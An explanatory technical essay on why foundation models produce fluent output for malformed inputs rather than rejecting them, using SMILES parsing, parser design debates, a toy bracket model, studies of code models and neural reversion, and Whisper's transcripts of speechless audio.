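# Why foundation models answer malformed inputs instead of rejecting them

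## Malformed inputs and what a parser does with them

A malformed input is data that breaks the rules of its format or subject, or that refers to missing evidence. Common examples are truncated files, mistyped formulas, and forms with a birth date in the future. Conventional software handles many such inputs with a parser, a program that reads text according to a grammar and builds a structure from it. When the text does not fit the grammar, the parser stops and reports an error. A foundation model given a malformed input usually produces fluent, plausible output without flagging the problem.

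A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind chat assistants. More broadly, the term also covers scientific models that forecast the weather or predict protein shapes. Most foundation models are generators, meaning they take an input and produce a structured output, such as a text, a transcript, a weather field, a molecular structure or a robot's next movement.

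### Malformed and unfamiliar

An input is valid if it follows the rules of its format and subject and includes any evidence it refers to. Validity doesn't depend on which model receives the input. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a particular model if it is unlike the inputs in that model's training data. The clearest case is an input outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that can occur in that distribution.

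SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as text, shows why the two ideas need separate names. Letters stand for atoms, `=` for a double bond and `#` for a triple bond. Parentheses enclose a side branch, and a pair of matching digits marks two atoms that join to close a ring. Hydrogen atoms and single bonds are usually left out, so the reference chapter *SMILES* gives ethanol as `CCO` and hydrogen cyanide as `C#N`. Aspirin is `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`.

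Cubane, whose eight carbon atoms sit at the corners of a cube, can be written as `C12C3C4C1C5C2C3C45`. This string is valid, but a model trained only on ordinary drugs would have seen very few like it. Adding an extra parenthesis to the string for aspirin makes it invalid, so it no longer describes a molecule, yet almost every character still matches a string that appears often in chemical texts. The broken string may not even be out of distribution, since web text contains many typing errors. A filter for unfamiliar inputs could therefore reject the cubane and accept the broken aspirin.

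### Four kinds of invalid input

The simplest kind of malformed input is broken syntax, where the text violates the grammar of its format and a parser cannot build any structure from it. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example `C#C=C)`, which has a closing parenthesis but no opening one.

Without the parenthesis, `C#C=C` is well-formed but describes an impossible molecule. The middle carbon has a triple bond on one side and a double bond on the other, which adds up to five bonds, but carbon forms at most four. Tao and colleagues call such a string syntactically valid and semantically invalid.

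Missing or mismatched evidence is harder to spot, because each part of the input may be fine by itself. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, describe a test in which a model receives a chest X-ray and a request to diagnose a knee injury. That request could be answered with the right X-ray, but no further evidence would make it possible to give the recommended dose of a drug that does not exist. Xian and colleagues say developers should test how a pharmacy chatbot handles non-existent drugs, among other situations.

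Inputs can be malformed without an attacker being involved. An adversarial input is one that somebody has crafted to make a model commit a chosen error, and it can be valid in every respect, like a photograph with a faint pattern of noise over it. The categories overlap because attackers also send malformed data, and Xian and colleagues point out that accidentally deleting text or carelessly cropping an image can change a model's behaviour much as deliberate manipulation would. But researchers who study attacks look for the worst that a clever opponent can do, whereas those who study malformed inputs want to know what happens after ordinary faults, such as when the microphone is off or half the file is missing.

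### One broken string in a rule-based program

Tao and colleagues use this variant of aspirin as a worked example:

`CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O)`

The string has two more characters than the one for aspirin: an equals sign after the second `1` and a parenthesis at the end. A chemistry program typically reads such a string in three stages.

The first stage, tokenising, cuts the string into units and checks that each is a symbol of the notation. All 26 characters here are legitimate symbols, so this stage finds no error. A letter such as Q, which stands for no element, would have stopped the parser here.

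The parser then reads the string from left to right and keeps a record of the branches still open. The variant opens a branch at character 3 and closes it at character 6, then opens another at 21 and closes it at 24. Character 26 is a closing parenthesis with no open branch to close. *SMILES format using Smiley parser (smy)*, the manual page for a strict parser in the chemistry toolkit Open Babel, gives the error message for this fault as "Unmatched branch closing", with a marker under the place where it occurred. RDKit, another chemistry toolkit, prints an error message and returns the Python value `None` instead of a molecule. For the opposite fault, a branch that is never closed, a loop in RDKit's *SmilesParse.cpp* reports every parenthesis left open and then abandons the string.

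RDKit has not yet checked the chemistry at this point. If the user deletes the last parenthesis, the string parses and reaches the third stage, the valence check, which adds up the bonds at each atom and compares the total with what the element can form. The ring carbon just before the added equals sign has a double bond to one ring neighbour, a single bond to the other and a double bond out of the ring, for a total of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The carbon after the sign also has five, with two bonds to the ring, two to one oxygen and one to the other. RDKit returns `None` for this string too, with a message that the valence of a particular atom is "greater than permitted". To get aspirin, the user has to remove the equals sign as well.

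The order of a parser's stages affects which errors get counted. Tao and colleagues used RDKit's error messages to classify the invalid strings that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. About half had faulty parentheses and roughly 22% had valence errors. The classification records only the first error in each string, so a valence error goes uncounted if RDKit finds a faulty parenthesis first. The share of chemically impossible strings may therefore be higher than 22%.

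Janz, van der Westhuizen and colleagues (2017) describe the parser's job in general terms in *Learning a Generative Model for Validity in Complex Discrete Structures*. An alphabet of *C* characters allows *C*ᵀ strings of length *T*, and a validator is a function *v* that assigns 1 to the valid ones and 0 to the rest. Compilers and SMILES parsers are practical examples. The function applies only to complete strings, so `CC(=O` is invalid even though two more characters turn it into acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`. The paper therefore defines a second function, *ṽ*, which assigns 1 to the beginning of a string if at least one continuation would make the whole string valid. For the aspirin variant, *ṽ* falls to 0 at character 19, the added equals sign, because every continuation leaves a carbon with five bonds. The parser reads seven characters further and stops at a different fault.

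### The same string in a language model

A language model also begins by tokenising, but in a different sense. Its tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number, without applying any grammar of molecules. Vocabularies generally include the individual characters or bytes, so any text can be tokenised, and the parenthesis that stopped the parser is just another token. The model turns the numbers into vectors, passes them through its layers by multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Aspirin and its broken variant go through the same operations, which include no instruction to return `None` if the brackets do not match.

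The model's reply is less certain. If the user has asked for the compound's solubility, the model may well write a paragraph about aspirin. It may instead point out that the string has a stray parenthesis, or, if it can run code, call RDKit and report the result. But when the model points out the error unaided, it is still only generating probable text. Nothing guarantees that it will report the error, even if its internal state differs between valid and invalid strings.

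The lack of enforced rules also shows in what language models write. Tao and colleagues gave GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) ten worked examples and asked it to write SMILES strings for molecules described in words. About 10% of its strings were invalid. Later models may do much better, but a lower error rate would not mean that they check their strings against the rules.

### What written rules miss

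A parser's rules let some errors through and reject some usable inputs, so the parser is not simply the better design.

Changing the last letter of the aspirin string from O to C gives `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)C`, which passes every stage but describes a different real molecule, 2-acetylphenyl acetate. Such errors are probably not rare. Janz and colleagues replaced each character in known valid strings with a random symbol with 5% probability, and about half of the resulting strings were valid. (Some of these will have come through unchanged, so the figure overstates how often a real typing error survives.) Schemas, which specify the fields a record must contain and the types and ranges of their values, have the same weakness. A schema that requires an age between 0 and 120 will accept 43 for a patient who is 34.

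The opposite failure is a false rejection, in which a parser rejects an input that is valid or at least harmless. *schrodinger.rdkit.rdkit_nonstrict module*, from the chemistry software company Schrödinger, describes one case. A patch introduced a stricter model of valence, under which argon cannot form covalent bonds unless it carries a charge. But one component used Ar, the symbol for argon, as a placeholder for a group of atoms, so the parser began rejecting that component's strings. The company temporarily worked around the problem by adding a second parser that does not enforce strict valences.

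Parsers for the same format sometimes differ in what they accept as valid. On a mailing list for RDKit developers, Boström (2018), in *smiles parsing*, reported that a script with ring-closure numbers inside parentheses worked in OEChem, another toolkit, but that RDKit rejected the notation. Dalke (2018), in *smiles parsing*, answered that two published descriptions of SMILES require the number to follow its atom directly. His own program showed exactly where parsing had stopped and why, while RDKit reported only "syntax error".

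Rules also cover only what someone wrote down. The Python parser partialsmiles reports a valence error when an atom's valence is not on a list of allowed values, so the check is only as good as the list. Even a rule that everyone agrees on can miss cases. An RDKit user found that the program accepted `O=C(CC1SCCC1)c1coooo1N`, in which an uncharged oxygen has three bonds. RDKit then wrote its own SMILES string for the molecule and rejected that string when reading it back. In *SMILES validation question*, the maintainer, signing as greg, called this a bug.

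Users also switch the rules off. *Sanitization options and molecule parsing* (Landrum, 2025) shows that RDKit accepts a fluorine atom with two bonds, one more than fluorine can form, if the user disables the chemistry check. Disabling it can be reasonable, because whole-number bonds are a simplification that suits carbon better than metals. In the forum thread *Compound sanitization different between Knime Node and RDKit in Python*, RDKit rejects a compound because of a calcium atom with a valence of eight, but processes it when the user sets the program to ignore valence errors.

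### Tolerant parsing against full recognition

Software engineers have argued for decades about how strict a receiving program should be. The tolerant position goes back to Jon Postel and RFC 760, the 1980 Internet Protocol specification. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish standards and advice.) Postel wrote that an implementation should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) notes that he gave his reason in the sentence just before, which was that people might interpret the specification differently. Tolerant receivers kept the network running while the standards were still rough.

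*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), by Thomson and Schinazi, criticises later uses of the robustness principle. They object to programs tolerating input that the specification doesn't provide for, but not to programs surviving software defects or withstanding attacks. A tolerant program may silently drop a faulty message, or it may process the message according to what the sender probably meant. The second policy is close to what a foundation model does with everything it receives.

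The case against accepting faulty messages rests on the long-term effects. If receivers accept them, the developers of the sending programs never learn of the fault. Other programs come to depend on it, and eventually every new program has to reproduce it. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, some widely deployed servers broke off the connection whenever a client's opening message ended in an empty extension field. Client developers had to learn about this bug and arrange their messages around it. With strict receivers, by contrast, a faulty new program fails immediately, and its developer gets an error message to work from.

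Thomson and Schinazi allow for exceptions. Many people who write HTML, the language of web pages, are not experts, and leniency makes it more accessible to them. BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, once required implementations to reset the whole session after an invalid update. Many implementers ignored that requirement and chose milder responses, and a later standard turned their practice into precise rules for each type of error. The advice also assumes that someone can update the software. The Internet Architecture Board approved the document broadly but not unanimously, because engineers had doubts about how widely the guidance applies.

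Researchers in language-theoretic security, or LangSec, favour strict parsing because they are concerned with attackers. Their slogan is "Full Recognition Before Processing!" They observe that the code that checks a program's input is often scattered among the code that acts on it, a pattern they call a shotgun parser. Such a program may already have acted on the earlier parts of a message by the time it reaches the faulty part. The LangSec remedy is to define the permitted inputs with a formal grammar and use a recogniser to check the whole input before the program acts on any of it.

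This works only if the input language is simple enough. LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* warns that for complex languages, it may be undecidable whether an input belongs to the language, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. SMILES has a manageable grammar, but nobody has written one for sensible questions about photographs. Much of the appeal of foundation models is that they work without one, coping with typing errors, dialect and half-finished sentences that a strict recogniser would reject. LangSec's programme is therefore hard to apply to a chat assistant as a whole, though it suits the molecules, tables and commands that pass through one. The argument in RFC 9413 applies better to chat assistants. It depends on the sender learning of the fault and being able to correct it, and a model that silently guesses what the sender meant removes that opportunity.

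### Reject, repair, flag, extend

A program can do one of four things with a bad input. It can reject, or decline, the input by returning an error, an empty output or a statement that it cannot process it. RDKit, for example, rejects an input by returning `None`. A rejection is hard to mistake for a result, but somebody still has to notice it. RDKit's documentation recommends testing whether each molecule loaded correctly, and its sample code skips the ones that did not. A user who copies that code and never counts the records can lose part of a data set without knowing.

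Repairing an input means turning it into a valid one and processing the result. RDKit makes small repairs. The string `C[C@H](F)C` marks an atom as left- or right-handed when that atom has no handedness, and Landrum shows that the standard parser removes the mark and returns a molecule. SmiSelf, a program by Tao and colleagues, makes more extensive repairs. It skips unmatched parentheses and then rebuilds the molecule in SELFIES, a notation in which every string of permitted symbols represents a valid molecule. If a bond would exceed an atom's bonding limit, the SELFIES rules lower the bond's order. These rules turn the aspirin variant into aspirin.

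`C#C=C` is harder to repair, because several one-character edits make it valid. Deleting the equals sign gives `C#CC`, changing `#` to `=` gives `C=C=C`, and deleting the `#` gives `CC=C`. These are three different molecules, and nothing in the faulty string favours any of them. In measurements by Tao and colleagues, SmiSelf raised the valid share of GPT-4's strings from 89.9% to 100%, but the share that exactly matched the intended molecule only went from 28.0% to 28.2%. On those rounded figures, about one repaired string in fifty became the right molecule. When GPT-3.5 did the repairs, validity rose to 98.1% and exact matches stayed at 28.0%. The invalid strings may have come disproportionately from difficult descriptions, where GPT-4 had made mistakes beyond the one that made the string invalid. Even so, the fact that a repaired string passes the parser is weak evidence that the repair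 recovered what the writer meant.

Flagging an input means processing it and attaching a warning. For a foundation model, the warning is often a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. The score is useful only if it drops when the input is bad and someone reads it.

A generator extends a malformed input when it carries on as though the input were valid. It may do this by imputation, filling in the missing or invalid part with what is most likely given the rest, or by reversion, falling back on the output that would be best if the input were unknown. A paragraph on aspirin in reply to the broken string would be an imputation, and quite possibly a helpful one. A wrong guess causes a silent failure, which is a wrong output with no sign that anything went wrong. A repair program such as SmiSelf has a step that identifies a fault, so its developers could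 have it report the fault. Extension needs no such step, but developers can add one outside the model with a gate, a separate check that determines whether an input reaches the model or an output leaves it.

The right response to a malformed input depends on the application, and developers can specify it in advance. In Xian and colleagues' sample specification for a pharmacy chatbot, the system must handle typing errors, may refuse if a patient will not supply enough information, and must refuse requests for prescription drugs. The specification also lists questions about non-existent drugs, but does not set a response. Testing of such behaviour is patchy. Of the more than 50 biomedical foundation models that Xian and colleagues examined, 31.4% came with no robustness assessment, and only 5.9% came with an evaluation on shifted data.

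## Why a trained generator has an output for every input

A parser stops at a fault because its programmers wrote a rule for stopping. A generator needs no rule to continue past one, because of how it computes its outputs and what its training does and does not measure.

### The argument in three steps

A generator defines a probability distribution over outputs for each input, written *p*(output | input). A language model builds this distribution one token at a time. Its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score *z*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(*z*) for each token by the sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens. The probabilities are always positive and add up to one, whatever the scores were. If a strange input left every score at zero, each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a probability of 1 in 50,000, and the program would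 still pick one. Generators that output numbers, as many weather models do, also produce an output for any array of the right size, because multiplication and addition always give a result. An array of the wrong size causes an error, but that check doesn't test whether the values describe plausible weather.

The second step concerns training, which adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. For a language model the loss is usually the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the training pairs of input *x* and output *y*. An input outside the support never enters this average, so two models with the same outputs on every training input have the same loss, even if their outputs on a malformed input are completely different. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, state that if no training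 example for a model that answers questions about images has a missing or unrelated image, the loss does not depend on what the model answers in those cases (and even on valid examples, ignoring the image raises the loss only a little when the question reveals the answer). Training still indirectly affects the outputs for malformed inputs, since all inputs pass through the same weights, but the loss does not measure that effect.

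Third, declining is itself an output. "This file is damaged" is a string of tokens like any other, and a user will see it only if the model gives it a high probability. Training raises the probability of the outputs in the training examples, so if none of them is a refusal, training does nothing to make refusals likely. A model that can only output weather fields cannot output a refusal.

### A model trained on six brackets

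A model small enough to work out by hand shows all of this. It is trained on the single string `()()()` and predicts each symbol from the one before. A start marker precedes the string and an end marker follows it, so there are seven symbols to predict: three opening brackets, three closing brackets and the end marker. In the training string, `(` is always followed by `)`, so the model gives `)` a probability of 1 after `(`. The symbol after `)` is `(` twice and the end marker once, so after `)` the model gives `(` a probability of 2/3 and the end marker 1/3.

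When it starts from nothing, the model writes one or more `()` pairs in a row, so all its brackets match. Suppose a user supplies the beginning `())(`. The third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened, and no continuation can repair that, so a parser would stop there. The model's next symbol depends only on the last one, `(`, so it continues with `)` at probability 1. A confidence score based on next-symbol probability would be as high as for a valid string.

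The model's probabilities contain evidence of the fault. They give `)` a probability of 0 straight after another `)`, so the model could never have written `())(` itself. The probability of a continuation given a beginning is defined as the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the beginning. Here both are 0, so the result is undefined. The program still runs because it does not calculate the probability of a beginning that the user has supplied. A developer could add that calculation and reject any input with a probability of 0.

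The loss does not reward adding a check for malformed input. The model assigns the training string `()()()` a probability of 1 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 × 1/3 = 4/27. A second model could assign it the same probability but also count open brackets and stop with an error at `())`. Both models would have the same loss, so training would not favor the second.

Adding an error symbol, `!`, to the vocabulary would not help by itself. It never follows anything in the training data, so its probability is 0. If the developer adds one to every count, a common correction for small samples, the probability of `!` after each bracket becomes 1/7 in both valid and malformed strings.

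### Three ways to fill the gap

The bracket model does stop when it has no probabilities for what comes next. Given `(?`, a plain lookup table would find no entry for `?` and report an error, much as a parser does. Designers of statistical language models avoided this with back-off, in which the program uses more general statistics when the specific ones are missing. In this example, reversion gives the overall frequencies of 3/7 for `(`, 3/7 for `)` and 1/7 for the end.

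Imputation gives a different result for the same input. Suppose the designer treats `?` as a smudged symbol and lets the model guess what it was. After `(` the only candidate is `)`, so the model proceeds as if the input were `()` and gives `(` a probability of 2/3 and the end 1/3. Another closing bracket now has probability 0, compared with 3/7 under reversion. Ahmed and colleagues also describe models' answers about missing images as imputation. If the model averages over the images that its training data make likely for a question, the result is close to its answer for the single most likely image. They assume that the model averages in this way and do not derive it from the loss.

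The part of `())(` that the model used looked normal, so the model didn't fill anything in or fall back on anything.

A large network has no visible switch between these behaviours and may mix them. An output produced by reversion tends to have a low confidence score and to resemble the outputs for other strange inputs. A continuation of a locally normal pattern may have neither feature, which would make it harder to detect.

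*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) tests trained networks in the same situation as the bracket model. The networks learn a formal language such as *aⁿbⁿ*, whose strings have equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s, with all the *a*'s first. They are then given prompts that break one of these rules, for example by putting a *b* before an *a*, and so have zero probability in the training distribution. The test measures whether the completed string still obeys the other rule. A high score means that the network continued a broken string in an orderly way, which is useful for some purposes, but a parser is meant to reject such a string.

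### Code models that continue a faulty beginning

Program code is a good place to look for such continuations in practical models, because the beginning of a program can be checked against a description of what the program should do. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave code models a task description and the first lines of a solution, into which they had planted a fault. The lines still parsed but did not match the description. In one example, the function should report whether an account balance ever falls below zero, but the faulty line subtracts each transaction instead of adding it. The model wrote a different ending from the one it wrote after the correct line, but the finished function still gave the wrong result for deposits of 1 and 2.

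Dinh and colleagues made 1,896 such cases from HumanEval, a set of introductory programming problems, by changing an operator into its opposite. They tested four models with between 350 million and 6 billion parameters. The models solved 41.1–54.9% of the problems at the first attempt when given a correct beginning, 0.5–3.1% when given a faulty one, and 3.9–9.3% when given none, so they did worse with a faulty beginning than without one. In a second data set, built from rejected and accepted coding contest submissions by the same people, the faulty beginnings lowered the rate from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%. In 90% of the best model's failures that the researchers inspected, the fault had not changed the model's common completions.

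Part of the drop comes from how they selected the cases. They kept a faulty beginning only if it failed when joined to the original ending, so a model that repeats that ending always fails. But unlike the brackets, many of these beginnings still allowed a correct ending. In one case, where `!=` had become `==`, a model made the program work by adding a `continue` statement.

One remedy in the paper uses the kind of evidence that the bracket model did not use. A program compares the probability of each token in the given lines with that of the most likely token at that point, and a second model rewrites the line with the widest gap. For the best of the four models, this raised success on the faulty HumanEval cases from 3.1% to 24.9% but lowered success on correct beginnings from 54.9% to 49.6%. On the contest problems, with a high threshold for rewriting, success on correct beginnings fell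 only slightly, from 37.8% to 37.0%, but success on faulty ones rose only from 4.3% to 7.2%.

These models are small and old by today's standards, and their format only let them continue the given lines, not change them. Later tests help separate the effect of that restriction from a tendency to accept whatever the input contains. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, studied fill-in-the-middle, a format common in code editors, where the model sees the code on both sides of a gap and writes only what goes between. They planted errors within a few lines of the gap and counted exact matches with the intended code. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 0.0% because they could not edit the faulty lines. Chat versions of the two models that could also edit the surrounding lines scored 14.0% and 24.5%, and a version fine-tuned for such edits scored 33.0%. On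 the original benchmark, without planted errors, DeepSeek's chat model scored about 56%. The format therefore explains the scores of zero, but much of the loss in accuracy remains even when the model can correct the errors.

*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) found a similar effect when it tested models on adapting code that contained mismatches with its new setting. GPT-4o got 53.20% of the tasks right with the mismatches present and 68.67% without them, and DeepSeek-V3 got 53.24% and 71.06%. As in the 2023 experiment, the models did worse with faulty code than with none, but the drop was far smaller.

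A model can produce a faulty continuation even when the beginning is sound. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, cut off real Java programs just before a line in which a programmer had once made a mistake. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of those lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. Across seven models, 44.44% of the mistakes were identical to the historical one. The models may well have seen the old versions in training, so memorisation could explain much of this. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) also found that code models produced the faulty version of a line more often than the corrected one. Yet the corrected version did better on a score based on the least probable token in each version, so here too the probabilities contained information that was missing from the generated text.

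GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder all date from 2024. Many current coding tools also run the code and return any error messages to the model, which restores a rule-based check.

### Reversion to the best constant answer

Nobody programs back-off into a neural network, but something like it can appear there anyway. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call the value to which networks revert the optimal constant solution. It is the constant output *c* that gives the lowest average loss on the training data when the network has to ignore the input:

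*c* minimises (1/*N*) Σ loss(*c*, *yᵢ*), where *yᵢ* is the correct output for example *i* out of *N*.

For cross-entropy, the −log *p* loss from the second step of the argument, this constant is the overall frequencies, which are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 for the brackets. For squared error, it is the mean of the training values. A network that predicts both a mean and a spread reverts to the overall mean and a wide spread.

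Kang and colleagues trained image and text networks on eight data sets with three kinds of loss, then tested them on shifted data, such as sketches instead of photographs, or blurred faces. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the test data from the training data. Its score ranged from 0.5, when it could not tell them apart, to 1, when it always could. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution. This trend was fairly consistent across losses and architectures.

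Kang and colleagues give a two-part explanation. First, the weight matrices of a trained network respond strongly only to the few feature directions that training inputs occupy. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink as they pass through the later layers. Second, the output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues calculated a late layer's output with the input's contribution set to zero, the result was close to the optimal constant solution. They also proved versions of both parts, but only for simplified networks.

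There were exceptions. Adversarial images of digits produced larger features than ordinary ones and moved the output away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to its constant output when the faces were blurred, but it predicted higher ages as impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, it processed the noise as familiar evidence of age.

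The networks in these experiments mostly sorted images into classes or estimated a number. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for the same pattern in Llama 2 7B, a language model. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions, which means they trained it further on a smaller data set. One version of the data spread the correct answers evenly over A to D. In the other, the correct answers to questions unfamiliar to the model were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first version approached an even spread, and those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C. The language model had reverted to the best constant for the unfamiliar part of its fine-tuning data, rather than for the data as a whole.

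Reversion also depends on the network's architecture. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a network that predicts an unbounded number can diverge instead if it has no normalisation layers, which keep internal values within a range. Its output then keeps extending along its last straight-line segment. The paper adds that reversion can be the more dangerous failure, because a plausible value from the middle of the usual range attracts less suspicion than one far outside it.

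Foundation models for tables show a related behaviour. TabPFN reads a set of example rows and predicts the missing value in a new one. In one test in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), the example inputs ranged from 1 to 2 and the new inputs from 2 to 10. TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the example outputs, and its error was 80.3% on the raw numbers and 85.4% on their logarithms. TabPFN succeeded on a periodic function once the inputs were mapped onto a circle, which placed the new points among the old ones. So whether an input falls outside the training range can depend on how it is represented, even when the weights stay the same.

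*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a stronger result for this family of models, prior-data fitted networks. The model gives the same prediction for all inputs far enough from the examples, so its accuracy on them equals the share that have that label. Attention weights the example rows by how well they match the new row, and the proof assumes that for such inputs it weights them all about equally. The model then averages over the whole table. The proof does not establish how often real inputs are strange enough to meet this assumption.

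### Learning what is valid from valid examples

The training data in the basic argument contain only valid examples, which raises the question of whether a model could learn where validity ends if it had enough of them. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) examines a version of this question for outputs, where the goal is a generator that covers as much of the real data as possible while almost never producing anything invalid.

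The two aims can conflict. A simple model of mathematical formulas can guarantee matching braces by closing each brace soon after opening it and never nesting pairs, but it then cannot produce many of the formulas people use. A model that fits real formulas more closely may write invalid ones. To limit invalid output, Hanneke and colleagues give the learner a validity oracle, a procedure that checks whether any proposed example is invalid. For formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, the compiler can serve as the oracle.

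They then construct a case where valid examples give the learner no information about the boundary. Each object is a list of *d* zeros and ones, and there is a secret set of *d*/3 positions. A list with fewer than *d*/6 ones is always valid, and a list with more is valid only if all its ones fall in the secret positions. Every training example contains exactly one 1, so for large *d* it would be valid whatever the secret was, and adding more such examples doesn't help. The learner can ask the oracle about lists with more ones, but for some exponentially large family of possible secrets, each question rules out at most one. The number of questions needed therefore grows exponentially with *d*, however much computing time the learner has.

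This lower bound applies to proper learning, in which the learner must return a generator from a family fixed in advance. If the learner may return one from outside the family (improper learning), polynomially many questions are enough. The algorithm relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting model among those that avoid every example already known to be invalid.

These theorems are about what a generator writes, and a generator that writes only valid strings may still fail to reject invalid input. The bracket model writes only valid strings from scratch, which would fully meet Hanneke and colleagues' requirement, yet it still continues `())(`. Valid examples also contain too little information to determine which inputs to reject. The string `()()()` is consistent with a rule that accepts all matching brackets, one that forbids nesting, and one that accepts only that string. The last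 rule would reject every malformed input, but also almost every valid one. To choose between the rules, a developer needs examples of invalid inputs, a parser, or assumptions about the format that do not come from the data.

### Could a model learn to decline without examples?

The loss neither rewards nor penalises refusals on inputs outside the support of the training data. Large models routinely handle tasks that differ from anything in their training data, so a model might generalise well enough to recognise and decline a malformed input without having seen an example.

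One example of a rejection is not enough to teach the bracket model which inputs are malformed. Suppose the training data also include the input `())` with the reply `!`, and the model learns only from the reply. The symbol `)` then has four recorded successors: `(` twice, the end once and `!` once. The model now declines a quarter of the time after any closing bracket, even in a valid `()`, and it still continues `())(` because that string ends in an opening bracket. With a memory of two symbols, the model declines whenever the input ends in `))`. It then rejects `())` and accepts `()()()`, but it also rejects the valid string `(())` and still continues `())(`. A model that counted open brackets would get all of these right, but other rules also fit the training data.

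Experiments on real networks support the objection better. In one, Kang and colleagues had a network either classify images into ten classes or abstain, with a reward of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The network learned to predict the reward for each choice, and the program took the choice with the highest prediction. The optimal constant solution, meaning the best predictions that ignore the image, is −3.5 for naming any class, since a fixed guess is right one time in ten, and 0 for abstaining. As noise in the test images increased, the system abstained more often, although its training data contained no noisy images. A standard classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. A model can therefore decline malformed inputs without having seen any in training. This requires that training include declining as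 an option with a known value, and that the inputs make the model's predictions revert to the optimal constant solution, which the impulse noise on faces did not.

Experiments by Kang and colleagues in 2024 show that, for language models, it matters which training questions are paired with refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on trivia questions in three ways. When every question was paired with its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were paired with "I don't know" instead, the model gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to random questions, the model gave that reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. All of these questions were valid, so the result applies to malformed inputs only to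 the extent that they are also unfamiliar to the model.

Ahmed and colleagues tested image models on invalid inputs. General refusal training did not produce the improvement they wanted, but training on examples with blank and wrong images did. The improvement generalised from these examples to a benchmark not used in training, where the share of invalid inputs that the model answered as if they were valid fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. Refusal also generalised too far, with one model refusing between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images across four training runs.

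The third step of the argument is therefore too strong if it means that a model needs an example for every kind of fault. Chat assistants usually have some examples even before any special training, because web text contains many replies saying that an attachment is missing or that a question makes no sense. It remains uncertain whether the model will give such replies to the right inputs, and grading that rewards guesses can make that less likely. A weather model trained only to turn one state of the atmosphere into the next has no output that means "this is not an atmosphere". However well it generalises, it can refuse an input only if its developers add a confidence score or a gate.

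## Speech recognition: audio with no speech in it

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, only partly fits the argument above. OpenAI trained it on some audio without speech and gave it a special token to output when nobody is talking, but it often writes text for such audio anyway. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that Whisper transcribed a jackhammer as "thank you" and a rooster as "i'm the best".

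A clip without speech is a case of missing evidence, because the file is valid but contains no words for the program to transcribe.

### How Whisper turns sound into text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes Whisper, a model trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. Its preprocessing code converts each segment into a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. Each segment therefore becomes about 3,000 columns of 80 numbers, whether it contains a lecture or only fan noise.

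An encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time. If *a* is the audio and *yₜ* the token at position *t*, the probability of a whole transcript is

*p*(*y* | *a*) = ∏ₜ *p*(*yₜ* | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *a*).

Each factor depends on both the audio and the text so far, so the decoder is a language model that also takes audio as input. When speech is clear, the audio largely determines the next word. Without speech, the decoder relies mostly on what transcripts usually contain, so after "thanks for" it is likely to predict "watching" regardless of the audio.

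### What it writes when nobody speaks

Researchers call text that has no basis in the audio a hallucination. In a recording of speech, it can be hard to tell a hallucination from a mishearing. A clip without speech avoids the problem because its correct transcript is empty. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, define the measure as

hallucination rate = (clips with a non-empty transcript) / (all clips).

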